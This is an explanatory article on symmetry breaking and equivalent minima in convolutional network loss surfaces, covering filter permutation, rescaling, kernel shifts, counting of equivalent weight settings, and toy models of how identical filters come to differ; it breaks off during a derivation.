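# Symmetry breaking and equivalent minima in the loss surfaces of convolutional networks

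## Convolutional filters, loss surfaces and symmetry breaking

A convolutional network is a type of neural network, especially common in image recognition, that slides small arrays of weights, called filters, across its input and records how strongly each patch matches them. Training adjusts the filters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The order of the filters within a layer does not affect what the network computes, so every good setting of the weights has a great many exact copies that differ only in the order of the filters. A training run starts from random weights, with filters that all do roughly the same thing, and ends at or near one of these settings, with filters that have different roles. Physicists call this kind of change, from a symmetric state to an asymmetric one, symmetry breaking. How well the physical picture fits a real network and in what sense the many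 possible end points are equivalent are both less obvious than they look.

### The convolutional layer

An image enters the network as a few grids of numbers, one for each colour. Each grid is a channel. If the input has channels $x_1, \dots, x_C$, then filter $j$ computes, at position $(p,q)$,

$$z_j(p,q) = b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_{u,v} W_{j,k}(u,v)\,x_k(p+u,\,q+v).$$

Here $W_{j,k}$ is the slice of filter $j$ that multiplies channel $k$, and $b_j$ is the scalar bias. The sum over $u$ and $v$ covers a small window, often 3 by 3, and the layer uses the same weights at every position. The layer then applies a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$, which sets negative values to zero. The grid $a_j$ is output channel $j$, and the next layer takes all the output channels as input.

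PyTorch's documentation page *Conv2d* gives an example of a convolutional layer with 16 input channels and 33 filters of size 3 by 3. Each filter has 16 × 9 = 144 weights and a bias, so the layer has 33 × 145 = 4,785 parameters. By default, PyTorch draws each parameter at random from the same interval, here −1/12 to 1/12. The layer's formula and this initialization procedure treat all filters alike, so if two filters have different roles after training, the difference came from the random draw and the course of training.

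### A surface that stays put

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and biases together. The training loss, in the form that Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, use, is an average over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the gap between them. The loss surface is the graph of $L$, with one horizontal axis for every weight and the loss as the height.

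The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope along each axis and points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent steps the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L$, with a step size set by the learning rate $\alpha$. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at each step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. The estimate is noisy at any one step but correct on average. Batches typically contain on the order of 100 examples, according to Grosse's *Lecture 8* from a University of Toronto course on neural networks.

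For a given architecture, dataset and penalty, $L$ assigns a fixed value to each $\theta$, so training moves $\theta$ but does not change the surface. Each batch, however, has a slightly different surface. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), who measured the loss over the full training set in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, caution that the batches could have awkward structure that the total lacks. Huang and Deng also point out that the surface depends on the data and typically shifts if the training protocol changes. But within one fixed problem, "the loss becomes non-convex early in training" cannot mean that the surface changes shape, and what it can mean depends on second derivatives.

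### Minima, saddles and curvature in two variables

Goodfellow and colleagues use a model so small that its whole surface fits in a picture: $y = w_1 w_2 x$, which should output 1 when $x = 1$. With half the squared error as the penalty, the loss is

$$L(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac12\,(w_1w_2 - 1)^2.$$

The loss is zero wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$. These points form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Every point on it is a global minimum, since the loss cannot go below zero.

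The gradient also vanishes at the origin, where the loss is ½. If $s = (w_1+w_2)/2$ and $d = (w_1-w_2)/2$, then $w_1w_2 = s^2 - d^2$, and the loss near the origin is approximately ½ + $d^2 - s^2$. The loss falls if the two weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs. The origin is therefore a saddle point, with the same shape as $x^2 - y^2$, the standard example in the *Optimization and Deep Learning* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

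The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, puts numbers on this:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 2w_1w_2-1 \\ 2w_1w_2-1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. At a critical point, where the gradient is zero, all-positive eigenvalues mean a minimum, all-negative ones a maximum, and a mixture a saddle. At the origin they are +1 and −1. At the minimum (1, 1) they are 2 and 0, and the zero is the curvature along the valley floor, where the loss is constant. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, define the index of a critical point as the fraction of its eigenvalues that are negative, so the origin has index ½ and the minima have index 0. In a network with ten million weights, a saddle with an index of 0.01 would have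 100,000 independent directions in which the loss curves downward.

A smooth function is convex if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere. The toy loss is not convex, because $H$ has a negative eigenvalue wherever $w_1w_2$ is below 1/3 or above 1. A run that starts from two equal, small, positive weights begins in a region with negative curvature. When both weights pass about 0.58, it enters a region where both curvatures are positive, and it stays there until it reaches (1, 1). Measuring the Hessian during this run would show negative curvature early and none later, even though the loss surface did not change. The same interpretation applies to real networks, whose weights early in training lie in, or have moved into, a region where some directions curve downward.

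Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that "early symmetry breaking is the most conspicuous example of non-convexity" in their experiments, which covered seven models. For each model, they evaluated the full loss at points on the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones. The loss mostly decreased smoothly after a flat stretch near the start. For their convolutional network, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the loss had a single barrier close to the initial weights, fairly wide but low. They suspected that this barrier might only reflect initial weights that were too large.

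The smooth fall in loss along the line from the initial to the trained weights has not held up well at larger scale. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found it again on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but in larger and more modern settings the loss stayed high until close to the trained weights. A barrier also separated the final weights from those reached soon after training began, so the easy descent was specific to lines from the initial point. A line is also only one direction among millions, and a smooth descent along it is compatible with negative curvature in many of the others. Symmetry seems to account for some of the roughness. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) cites experiments in which the loss fell more steadily along such lines once the network's permutation and scaling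 symmetries were removed.

### A ball on a symmetric hill

Along the diagonal $w_1 = w_2 = t$, the toy loss is $\tfrac12(t^2-1)^2$, which is symmetric about $t = 0$, with a hill there and valleys at $t = 1$ and $t = -1$. A ball balanced exactly on top of the hill stays there, but the slightest push sends it into one of the valleys. Its position is then no longer symmetric, although the loss still is.

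The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* describes spontaneous symmetry breaking as occurring when equations have a symmetry that some of their solutions lack, without any asymmetric term in the equations. Its example is a vertical stick under a growing load. Past a critical load, the straight position becomes unstable, and a tiny asymmetric disturbance determines which way the stick bends. The full set of possible bent positions still has the rotational symmetry that each one lacks.

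In the toy model, under gradient descent with very small steps, $s$ grows near the origin like $e^{t}$, where $t$ now stands for time, while $d$ shrinks like $e^{-t}$. Two runs that start almost together, at $s = 0.001$ and $s = -0.001$, finish in opposite valleys. Both first take about seven units of time (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to get away from the top, and for most of that time the loss hardly falls, which is called a plateau. Dauphin and colleagues give the general rule that, close to a saddle, the gradient step along the $i$-th direction is $-\lambda_i \Delta v_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue and $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement. The step always has the right direction, away from the saddle wherever the curvature is negative, but it is tiny if either the eigenvalue or the displacement is tiny.

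The filters in a convolutional layer are interchangeable. Grosse explains that if all the weights of ordinary hidden units start at zero, nothing distinguishes one unit from another and no learning occurs, whereas a small initial difference between two units will probably grow. Random initial weights break the symmetry by providing this difference.

The two kinds of symmetry breaking are only loosely analogous. A rising load makes the stick unstable, but ordinary training has no obvious counterpart to the load, because the weights start near a point that is already unstable. They are also never exactly at that point. Huang and Deng accordingly say that specialising units are "reminiscent of" symmetry breaking and that whether there is a sharp transition depends on the model. They also stress that the network remains exactly invariant under reordering. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) similarly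 notes that the loss surface is, by construction, invariant under any change of weights that leaves the output unchanged. If a layer ends up with one detector for vertical edges, filter 7 is as likely to be that detector as filter 20 over many random starts.

*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) proposes that jumps between degrees of symmetry, in either direction, dominate the whole of training. In its demonstration, the neurons started about $10^{-4}$ apart on average, and the times when pairs separated coincided well with periods of rapid learning. The proposal is still a hypothesis, and starting the neurons so close to symmetry favours it.

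### Three meanings of "equivalent minima"

People who call two minima equivalent may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the strictest sense, two settings of the weights are equivalent only if they compute exactly the same function. The statistician Cosma Shalizi uses this definition for weight matrices in the notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023). In the toy model, (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1) are equivalent in this sense because each gives $y = x$. Two convolutional networks that differ only in the order of their filters are also equivalent.

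In a weaker sense, two minima are equivalent if they have the same loss, or nearly so, even if they compute different functions. For example, the model $y = w_1x + w_2x^2$, trained on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$, has zero loss whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, but at $x = 2$ the weights (1, 0) give 2 and the weights (0, 1) give 4. Larger datasets constrain the function more, but such differences remain possible because the loss is an average, and two image classifiers can have the same average while making mistakes on different images. Zhao and colleagues' definitions distinguish weight changes that preserve the output on every input from those that preserve only the loss, or only the outputs on a particular batch of data.

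Finally, two minima may count as equivalent because a path of low loss connects them. In the first toy example, the loss rises to about 0.16 halfway along the straight line from (2, ½) to (½, 2), but stays at zero along the hyperbola. Two minima can therefore be connected even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them.

Two minima that compute the same function are not necessarily connected by a path of minima, or vice versa. In the toy model $y = w_1w_2x$, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but every path between them crosses a point where $w_1 = 0$ and the loss is ½. In the second toy, a straight line of zero loss joins (1, 0) to (0, 1), although the two points compute different functions. Connectivity also depends on the number of hidden units. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the minima of deep linear models as one continuous manifold, which is true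 of the first toy if it has a second hidden unit, but with only one, the minima form two separate pieces.

Goodfellow and colleagues also compared solutions from runs with different random seeds. On the straight line between two solutions, they found a barrier and no other minima. They interpreted the solutions as different ways of breaking the symmetry of the saddle at the origin, rather than as "fundamentally different solutions of varying quality". That may well be correct, but plotting the loss along a line can only show that the two solutions have similarly low loss, not that they compute the same function or that no curved path goes around the barrier. Huang and Deng's review describes a much more connected surface, with low-loss paths between separately trained networks, and suggests that it may amount to a single basin if differences in the order of units are ignored.

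Calling minima "equivalent" tends to conflate three questions. The first is which changes to a convolutional network's weights leave its output exactly the same, and how many copies of each minimum those changes produce. The second is whether, when two runs reach the same loss, reordering the filters can turn one network into the other or the two have learned different features. The third is whether a low-loss path between the two minima exists because of symmetry or because the network has more weights than the data can determine. A run may also end in a minimum that is worse than the best one, and reordering the filters does not lower its loss.

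## Weight changes that leave the network's output unchanged

Algebra nearly settles which changes to a network's weights leave its output exactly the same, and two adjacent layers are enough to show how. Let the first layer have filters $W_j$ with biases $b_j$, as before, and let the second have filters $V_i$ with biases $c_i$. With $p$, $u$ and $v$ standing for two-dimensional positions, the pair computes

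$$a_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_{k,u} W_{j,k}(u)\,x_k(p+u)\Big), \qquad y_i(p) = c_i + \sum_{j,v} V_{i,j}(v)\,a_j(p+v).$$

The channels $a_j$ are internal to the pair of layers, so a change to the first layer may alter them freely as long as a matching change to the second layer cancels the effect on $y$.

### Reordering the filters

Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the first layer's $n$ filters, and set

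$$W'_j = W_{\pi(j)}, \qquad b'_j = b_{\pi(j)}, \qquad V'_{i,j} = V_{i,\pi(j)}.$$

Channel $j$ is now the old channel $\pi(j)$, and $y_i$ is the same sum as before with its terms in a different order. In PyTorch's example layer, swapping filters 7 and 20 means exchanging their 144 weights each and their biases, then exchanging input slices 7 and 20 in every filter of the next layer. The argument holds for any activation function that the layer applies to every channel alike, not just ReLU. Permutation is the only symmetry shared by all four activation functions compared in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023): sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and leaky ReLU (a variant with a small slope for negative inputs).

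A channel can only be reordered or rescaled as a whole, because every position in it uses the same filter, as Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) point out in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that shuffling the nine weights inside a 3 by 3 kernel changes the network's behaviour, and that an earlier framework for convolutional weights did not distinguish such shuffles from permutations that preserve it. If the next layer is fully connected, channel $j$ supplies it with one input per position, and the weights on those inputs must be reordered or rescaled together. The data fix the order of the input colour channels and the output classes.

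### Rescaling and batch normalisation

ReLU has the property that $\max(0, az) = a\max(0,z)$ for any $a > 0$. One can therefore multiply a filter and its bias by $a$ and divide its outgoing weights by $a$:

$$W'_j = a\,W_j, \qquad b'_j = a\,b_j, \qquad V'_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{a}\,V_{i,j}.$$

Each filter has its own factor $a$. Such rescalings also generate each branch of minima in the toy model $y = w_1w_2x$. With ReLU, a negative $a$ does not preserve the output, since $\max(0,-z)$ is not $-\max(0,z)$. With tanh, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights preserves the output, but other rescalings do not.

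Reordering filters gives separate points with the same output, while rescaling a filter gives a continuous curve of them. If the loss depends on the weights only through the output, it is constant along this curve, so a minimum has zero curvature in that direction. Many training runs break this condition by adding weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If $A$ is the sum of squares of a filter's incoming weights and bias, and $B$ is that of its outgoing weights, then rescaling by $a$ changes their contribution from $A + B$ to $a^2A + B/a^2$. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so only one point on each curve minimizes the penalty. Reordered copies all have the same penalty because they contain the same numbers.

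Batch normalisation creates a scale invariance of a different kind. It is an extra step, usually between the convolution and the ReLU, that standardises each channel over the current batch of examples and all positions:

$$\hat z_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{z_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} + \beta_j,$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are learned. Multiplying $W_j$ and $b_j$ by $a > 0$ multiplies $z_j - \mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ by $a$ as well, and the ratio stays the same. The next layer needs no adjustment, which is why Zhao and colleagues treat this case separately from the ReLU one. The bias $b_j$ has no effect at all, because subtracting the mean removes it. If $a$ is negative, the ratio changes sign, but reversing the sign of $\gamma_j$ restores the output, so every normalised filter also has an exact copy with its weights negated.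 The ReLU rescaling is still available too, with $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ now in the role of the incoming weights.

In practice, the invariance is very slightly inexact because implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. At test time, the layer uses averages of $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ stored during training, so anyone who rescales a finished network has to rescale those averages too.

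The last layer of a classifier often has a continuous symmetry. The softmax function, which turns the scores for the classes into probabilities, gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the standard invariances. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged.

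### Moving a pattern inside its kernel

Permutation and rescaling also exist in fully connected networks. Convolution adds a third possibility, because a filter that looks for the same pattern one pixel further to the right produces the same channel, shifted. Choose a displacement $\tau$ for filter $j$ and set

$$W'_{j,k}(u) = W_{j,k}(u-\tau), \qquad V'_{i,j}(v) = V_{i,j}(v+\tau).$$

Substituting into the first layer gives

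$$\sum_{k,u} W_{j,k}(u-\tau)\,x_k(p+u) = \sum_{k,u} W_{j,k}(u)\,x_k(p+\tau+u),$$

so the new channel is $a'_j(p) = a_j(p+\tau)$. In the second layer, the same substitution turns $\sum_v V_{i,j}(v+\tau)\,a_j(p+v+\tau)$ back into $\sum_v V_{i,j}(v)\,a_j(p+v)$, which is the original contribution to $y_i$. The displacement can differ from filter to filter, but it has to be a whole number of pixels. McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, stress that this makes shifting a discrete symmetry, so it produces separate copies and no flat direction.

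The derivation assumes that nothing falls out of the window when the weights move. In one dimension, with kernels of three weights, the pair $W = (w_1, w_2, 0)$ and $V = (0, v_1, v_2)$ has room, and shifting by one gives $W' = (0, w_1, w_2)$ and $V' = (v_1, v_2, 0)$. Away from the borders, both pairs compute

$$v_1\max(0,\,b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2) + v_2\max(0,\,b + w_1x_2 + w_2x_3)$$

on three consecutive inputs. Both zeros are necessary. Ordinary training has no particular reason to leave a whole edge of a small kernel at exactly zero, and where the edge weights are merely small, the shift cuts them off and the output changes a little.

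Whether the shift symmetry is exact also depends on the image borders. It is exact if they are periodic, so that the right edge continues at the left. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) mentions that PyTorch offers this as circular padding. The symmetry is also exact if the layers use no padding, since every window then lies inside the grid. The more common zero padding, which surrounds each channel with zeros to preserve its size, breaks the symmetry near the edges. In the one-dimensional example, the last position of the shifted channel holds a response that the original network never computed, where the original second layer had a padding zero. At the other end, a response that the original network used is lost. Only the outermost output on each side changes, so the symmetry is a good approximation for a large image but may be a poor one for the tiny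 channels deep in a network.

The remaining condition concerns stride. A layer with stride $s$ applies its filters only at every $s$-th position, and *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* shows that such a layer is equivariant only to input shifts that are multiples of $s$. Shifts of patterns inside kernels are restricted in the same way, so $\tau$ must be a multiple of the first layer's stride, and the next layer's kernels move back by $\tau/s$. With a stride of 2 and a kernel 3 pixels wide, only a pattern confined to one outer column can be shifted. The second layer's stride adds no restriction.

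This trade-off also appears in signal processing, in blind deconvolution, the problem of recovering an unknown short kernel $a_0$ and an unknown sparse signal $x_0$ from their convolution. *On the Global Geometry of Sphere-Constrained Sparse Blind Deconvolution* (2019) explains that shifting the kernel by $\tau$ and the signal by $-\tau$, or scaling them by $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$, leaves the data unchanged. *Geometry and Symmetry in Short-and-Sparse Deconvolution* (2019) reports that shifted kernels truncated by the window appear as additional local minima. Similar minima seem plausible in convolutional networks, whose small windows would truncate most shifts, but the deconvolution analysis has no ReLU and only one kernel, so it is weak evidence at best.

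### What ReLU and convolution rule out

A network without activation functions has far more symmetries. If its layers are matrices, any invertible matrix $M$, including a rotation, can be inserted between them along with its inverse, since $W_2W_1 = (W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)$. With ReLU between the layers, $M$ must satisfy $M^{-1}\max(0, Mz) = \max(0,z)$ for every $z$. A quarter turn that sends $(1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$ fails this condition. ReLU leaves $(1,1)$ unchanged, so turning back gives $(1,-1)$, but applying ReLU directly to $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,0)$. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) give a short proof that an invertible matrix satisfies the condition only if it is a permutation times a diagonal matrix of positive numbers.

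The shift symmetry comes from the same rule. A one-dimensional convolution with periodic borders is multiplication by a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it moved one place along. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, analyse such a network with one kernel of $K$ weights, no activation function and a separate output weight for each position. Inserting further circulant matrices gives it $K$ continuous symmetries. With ordinary borders, only one of these, the rescaling between the two layers, remains exact. Adding a ReLU to the periodic version also leaves only one continuous symmetry, because a circulant matrix that is also a scaled permutation must be a shift times a positive number.

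Deng and colleagues prove the most general result. They consider maps of the whole weight space that are quasianalytic, a smoothness condition under which the Taylor series at one point determines the entire map. They show that any such map that preserves the network's function at every setting of the weights is a fixed permutation of channels combined with positive rescalings. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, at unit stride and without batch normalisation. Shifts do not contradict it, because they preserve the network's function only at settings where the kernels have empty edges and so do not extend to symmetries of the whole space.

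Some weight settings can therefore have equivalents that the theorem does not list. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, show that within the same ReLU architecture, some weight settings have only permutation and rescaling symmetries, while others have additional, hidden ones.

Flipping every kernel in every convolutional layer from left to right can change the network's output. Each channel becomes the mirror image of what the original network would have produced from the mirrored picture. If the network averages over positions before its last layer, the new function is $f'(x) = f(\text{mirrored } x)$, which is the same as $f$ only if the original network gives the same output for every picture and its reflection. The loss may still be the same, for instance if the training set contains every picture in both orientations, so mirroring can produce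 minima that are equivalent in loss but not in function.

The two cases nearly coincide in a network that has learned to ignore reflections. Bökman and Kahl trained a VGG11, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a loss term that rewarded equal outputs for a picture and its mirror image. Nearly all 64 filters in the first layer ended up either symmetric or matched by another filter that was their mirror image, so flipping all the filters does little more than reorder them. A second network, trained without this term but with mirrored pictures added to the data, showed the same pattern less exactly.

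### Residual connections tie layers together

So far each layer has had its own permutation. Residual networks, or ResNets, restrict this freedom because they add the input $h$ of a block of layers to the block's output $F(h)$ channel by channel, giving $h'_k = h_k + F_k(h)$.

Suppose an earlier layer reorders the channels of $h$. The first layer inside the block can compensate, so $F$ is unaffected, but the shortcut now adds $h_{\pi(k)}$ to $F_k(h)$, which mixes unrelated channels. To correct this, the last layer of the block must be reordered by the same $\pi$. The block's output is then the old output in the order $\pi$, so the next block needs the same reordering. All blocks in the chain therefore share one permutation and one set of scale factors, a condition Deng and colleagues write as $(P_l, D_l) = (P_{l-1}, D_{l-1})$, where $P$ and $D$ are the permutation and the rescaling of a block's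 output channels.

Channels inside a block can still be reordered independently, because no shortcut connects to them. A chain of blocks that must share an output channel order ends where the shortcut contains its own convolution, as it does in ResNets where the number of channels changes, because that convolution can accept one order and produce another. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has a stage of six blocks with 1,024 output channels each. Shortcuts reduce the number of joint orderings of these six outputs from $(1024!)^6$ to $1024!$.

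### Counting the copies

The $n$ filters in a layer can be ordered in $n!$ ways, and the counts for independent layers multiply. Michelucci (2022), in *On the High Symmetry of Neural Network Functions*, derives the product $n_1!\,n_2!\cdots$ for fully connected networks, where three hidden layers of 128 units give about $5.7 \times 10^{646}$ equivalent weight settings. For convolutional layers, each $n_i$ is the number of filters, though Michelucci left the details to a later paper. The kernel size and the number of positions where a filter is applied do not affect the count.

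Take a small classifier with convolutional layers of 6 and 16 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 120 and 84 hidden units, a layout common in textbook versions of the digit recogniser LeNet-5. The count is

$$6! \times 16! \times 120! \times 84! \approx 3 \times 10^{341}.$$

The filters contribute a factor of only about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ to this count, and the hidden units contribute the rest. Hidden units also contribute most of the permutations in larger networks. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives $10^{35{,}160}$ permutations for VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 4,096 units. The two fully connected layers account for about 26,000 of the 35,160 digits.

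The reported figure for ResNet-50, $10^{55{,}109}$, is too high because it is calculated as if all 49 convolutional layers on the network's main path could reorder their filters independently. The shortcuts require the blocks in each of the four stages to share one order for their outputs, which reduces the count to about $10^{25{,}638}$.

These products count the copies of a single minimum. They do not bound the number of minima that compute different functions. They also leave out the sign flips that batch normalisation allows and the continuous families that arise because rescaling turns each copy into a surface of equivalent settings.

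The factorial $n!$ is the number of ways to reorder a layer's $n$ filters, so it is an upper limit on the number of distinct weight settings that result. Shen notes that a hidden layer of $n$ units has $n!$ distinct copies if all its biases differ. But if two filters have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, swapping them leaves the weights unchanged, so a layer with $m$ identical filters has only $n!/m!$ distinct copies. Michelucci's statement that every setting has $n_1!\,n_2!\cdots - 1$ further equivalents is therefore not quite right for settings with identical filters.

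If two filters have the same incoming weights and bias but different outgoing weights, swapping them gives a new point in weight space. Only the sum $V_{i,1} + V_{i,2}$ affects the output, so one can gradually shift outgoing weight from one filter to the other. The two points therefore lie on a continuous set of equivalent settings, and counting them as separate minima would be misleading.

Dead filters have a similar effect. A ReLU filter is dead if its response is zero at every position of every input, so its outgoing weights can take any value. If 4 of 16 filters are dead and all their weights are zero, those four are identical, and the number of distinct copies falls from about $2 \times 10^{13}$ to $16!/4!$, or about $9 \times 10^{11}$. If their weights are not zero, reordering them gives different points, but those points again belong to a continuum, and a factorial no longer describes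 the set.

Training can favour both kinds of degeneracy. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, observes that swapping two units reflects the weight space across a mirror, the set of points where the two units have the same weights. Replacing their weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the average lowers the sum of squares by $\tfrac12\|w_1-w_2\|^2$, so weight decay pulls towards the mirror, and once the weights are on it, the gradient has no component pointing off it. Ziyin proves that with strong enough weight decay, every minimum lies on the mirror. A similar argument for the rescaling symmetry leads to units whose weights are all zero. Noise from small batches and a large learning rate can have the same effect even without weight decay. How strong the weight decay must be depends on the network and the data, because averaging two filters with different roles usually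 raises the rest of the loss, and a network in which every filter is useful may have no duplicates.

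## How identical filters become different

Gradient descent can never separate two filters that have exactly the same weights. This follows from the swap symmetry alone, and it is why training has to start from unequal weights. It is harder to explain how a small difference between filters grows into different roles, and how long that takes. The exact answers so far come from models much simpler than an image classifier.

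### Equal weights, equal gradients

Let $\theta_1$ stand for everything that belongs to filter 1: its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights in the next layer. Let $\theta_2$ do the same for filter 2, and hold all other weights fixed. Swapping the filters does not change the loss, so $L(a,b) = L(b,a)$ for any values $a$ and $b$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ gives

$$\nabla_1 L(a,b) = \nabla_2 L(b,a),$$

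where $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ are the gradients with respect to the first and second argument. If $b = a$, this becomes $\nabla_1 L(a,a) = \nabla_2 L(a,a)$. The two filters receive the same gradient, take the same step and are equal again afterwards, so by induction they stay equal for the whole run. Ziyin proves the result for any loss with a swap symmetry and gives convolutional filters as an example.

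The noise of SGD does not separate identical filters, because the loss on a single batch has the same symmetry as the full loss. Momentum and weight decay do not separate them either, since they give equal updates to equal weights with equal histories. The filters separate when something treats them differently, such as independent noise added to each weight, or dropout, which switches off a random selection of channels at each step.

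Both the incoming and the outgoing weights have to match. In the two-layer pair from the previous section, the gradient for filter $j$'s incoming weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{j,k}(u)} = \sum_{p:\,z_j(p)>0} x_k(p+u) \sum_{i,v} V_{i,j}(v)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i(p-v)}.$$

Two filters with the same $W$ but different $V$ generally receive different gradients at the first step, so randomizing one of the two layers is enough to make the filters differ. The values only need to be unequal, but drawing them at random is the easiest way to do this.

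Two ReLU filters can also stay proportional throughout training without being equal. Suppose all of one filter's weights, incoming and outgoing, are $c$ times the other's, for some positive $c$. Then its gradient is also $c$ times the other's, so the ratio never changes. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove both this and the equal case for a general kind of "unit" that can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. A single unit can compute anything that two equal or proportional units compute together. A layer of 33 identical filters would therefore behave like a layer with one filter throughout training. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of making two filters exactly equal or proportional.

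### Two kernels that compose to an edge detector

A network with two adjustable weights is small enough to solve completely. It has two layers, each with one kernel of two weights, and no activation function. The first weight of each kernel is fixed at 1, which removes the rescaling symmetry, so the kernels are $[1,-u]$ and $[1,-v]$. Together they should act like $[1,0,-1]$, which takes the difference between values two places apart and so responds to edges. Kernels compose in the same way as polynomials multiply:

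$$[1,-u] * [1,-v] = [1,\; -(u+v),\; uv].$$

The loss is the sum of the squared errors in the three entries,

$$L(u,v) = (u+v)^2 + (uv+1)^2.$$

The loss is zero only if $u+v=0$ and $uv=-1$, that is, at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. At either point, one kernel is $[1,-1]$, which subtracts neighbouring values, and the other is $[1,1]$, which adds them. The two minima differ only in which layer has which kernel.

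Swapping the kernels $u$ and $v$ of two successive layers leaves the loss unchanged because linear convolutions commute. A ReLU between the layers would generally destroy this symmetry. In a real network, the interchangeable filters are in the same layer, but the algebra of the swap is the same and the symmetry breaks in the same way.

The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = 2(u+v) + 2v(uv+1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2(u+v) + 2u(uv+1),$$

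and the two components agree when $u = v$, as the proof requires. At a critical point their difference must vanish, so $(u-v)(uv+1) = 0$. If $uv=-1$, the rest of the gradient forces $u+v=0$, which gives the two minima. If $u=v$, what remains is $2u(u^2+3)=0$, which gives the origin. The surface has no other critical points, and in particular no minimum with a higher loss.

At the origin the loss is 1. The Hessian is

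$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2+2v^2 & 4+4uv \\ 4+4uv & 2+2u^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which at $u=v=0$ has the eigenvalue 6 along the direction $(1,1)$ and −2 along $(1,-1)$. The origin is a saddle, and the way down from it is to make the kernels different. At both minima the two eigenvalues are 4.

Let $s=u+v$ and $d=u-v$. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the equations separate neatly:

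$$\dot d = 2(1+uv)\,d, \qquad \dot s = -(6+2uv)\,s.$$

Near the origin, $d$ grows as $e^{2t}$ while $s$ shrinks as $e^{-6t}$. If a run starts with $u=v$, $d$ stays at 0 and the run converges to the saddle, where the loss is 1. In any other run $d$ keeps its initial sign, so the sign of the initial difference, which may be tiny, determines which kernel ends up subtracting.

In a run that starts with $s=0$, the quantity $q=d^2/4$ obeys $\dot q = 4q(1-q)$, which can be solved exactly, and the loss is $(1-q)^2$. The loss falls to ¼ at a time close to $\tfrac12\ln(2/d_0)$, where $d_0$ is the initial difference. That is 2.3 units of time for $d_0 = 0.02$, 4.6 for 0.0002 and 6.9 for 0.000002, so each hundredfold reduction in the initial difference adds 2.3 units. The main drop, from a loss of 0.99 to 0.01, takes about 1.9 units in all three runs. The length of the plateau depends on the logarithm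 of the initial difference, but the steepness of the drop does not depend on the initial difference.

### Units that become alike before they separate

The classic account of such plateaus dates from 1995, when the physicists David Saad and Sara Solla derived exact equations for a two-layer network and traced its plateaus to the permutation symmetry of the hidden units (Mori and Weber, 2026, *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*). Their network, the soft committee machine, outputs the unweighted sum of its hidden units. In a teacher-student model, one such network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the fixed teacher, on random inputs. Because the teacher's weights are known, researchers can track whether each student unit approaches a particular teacher unit.

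If the student's weight vectors are $J_i$ and the teacher's are $B_n$, then for Gaussian inputs the student's error depends only on a few scalar products,

$$Q_{ij} = J_i\cdot J_j, \qquad R_{in} = J_i\cdot B_n,$$

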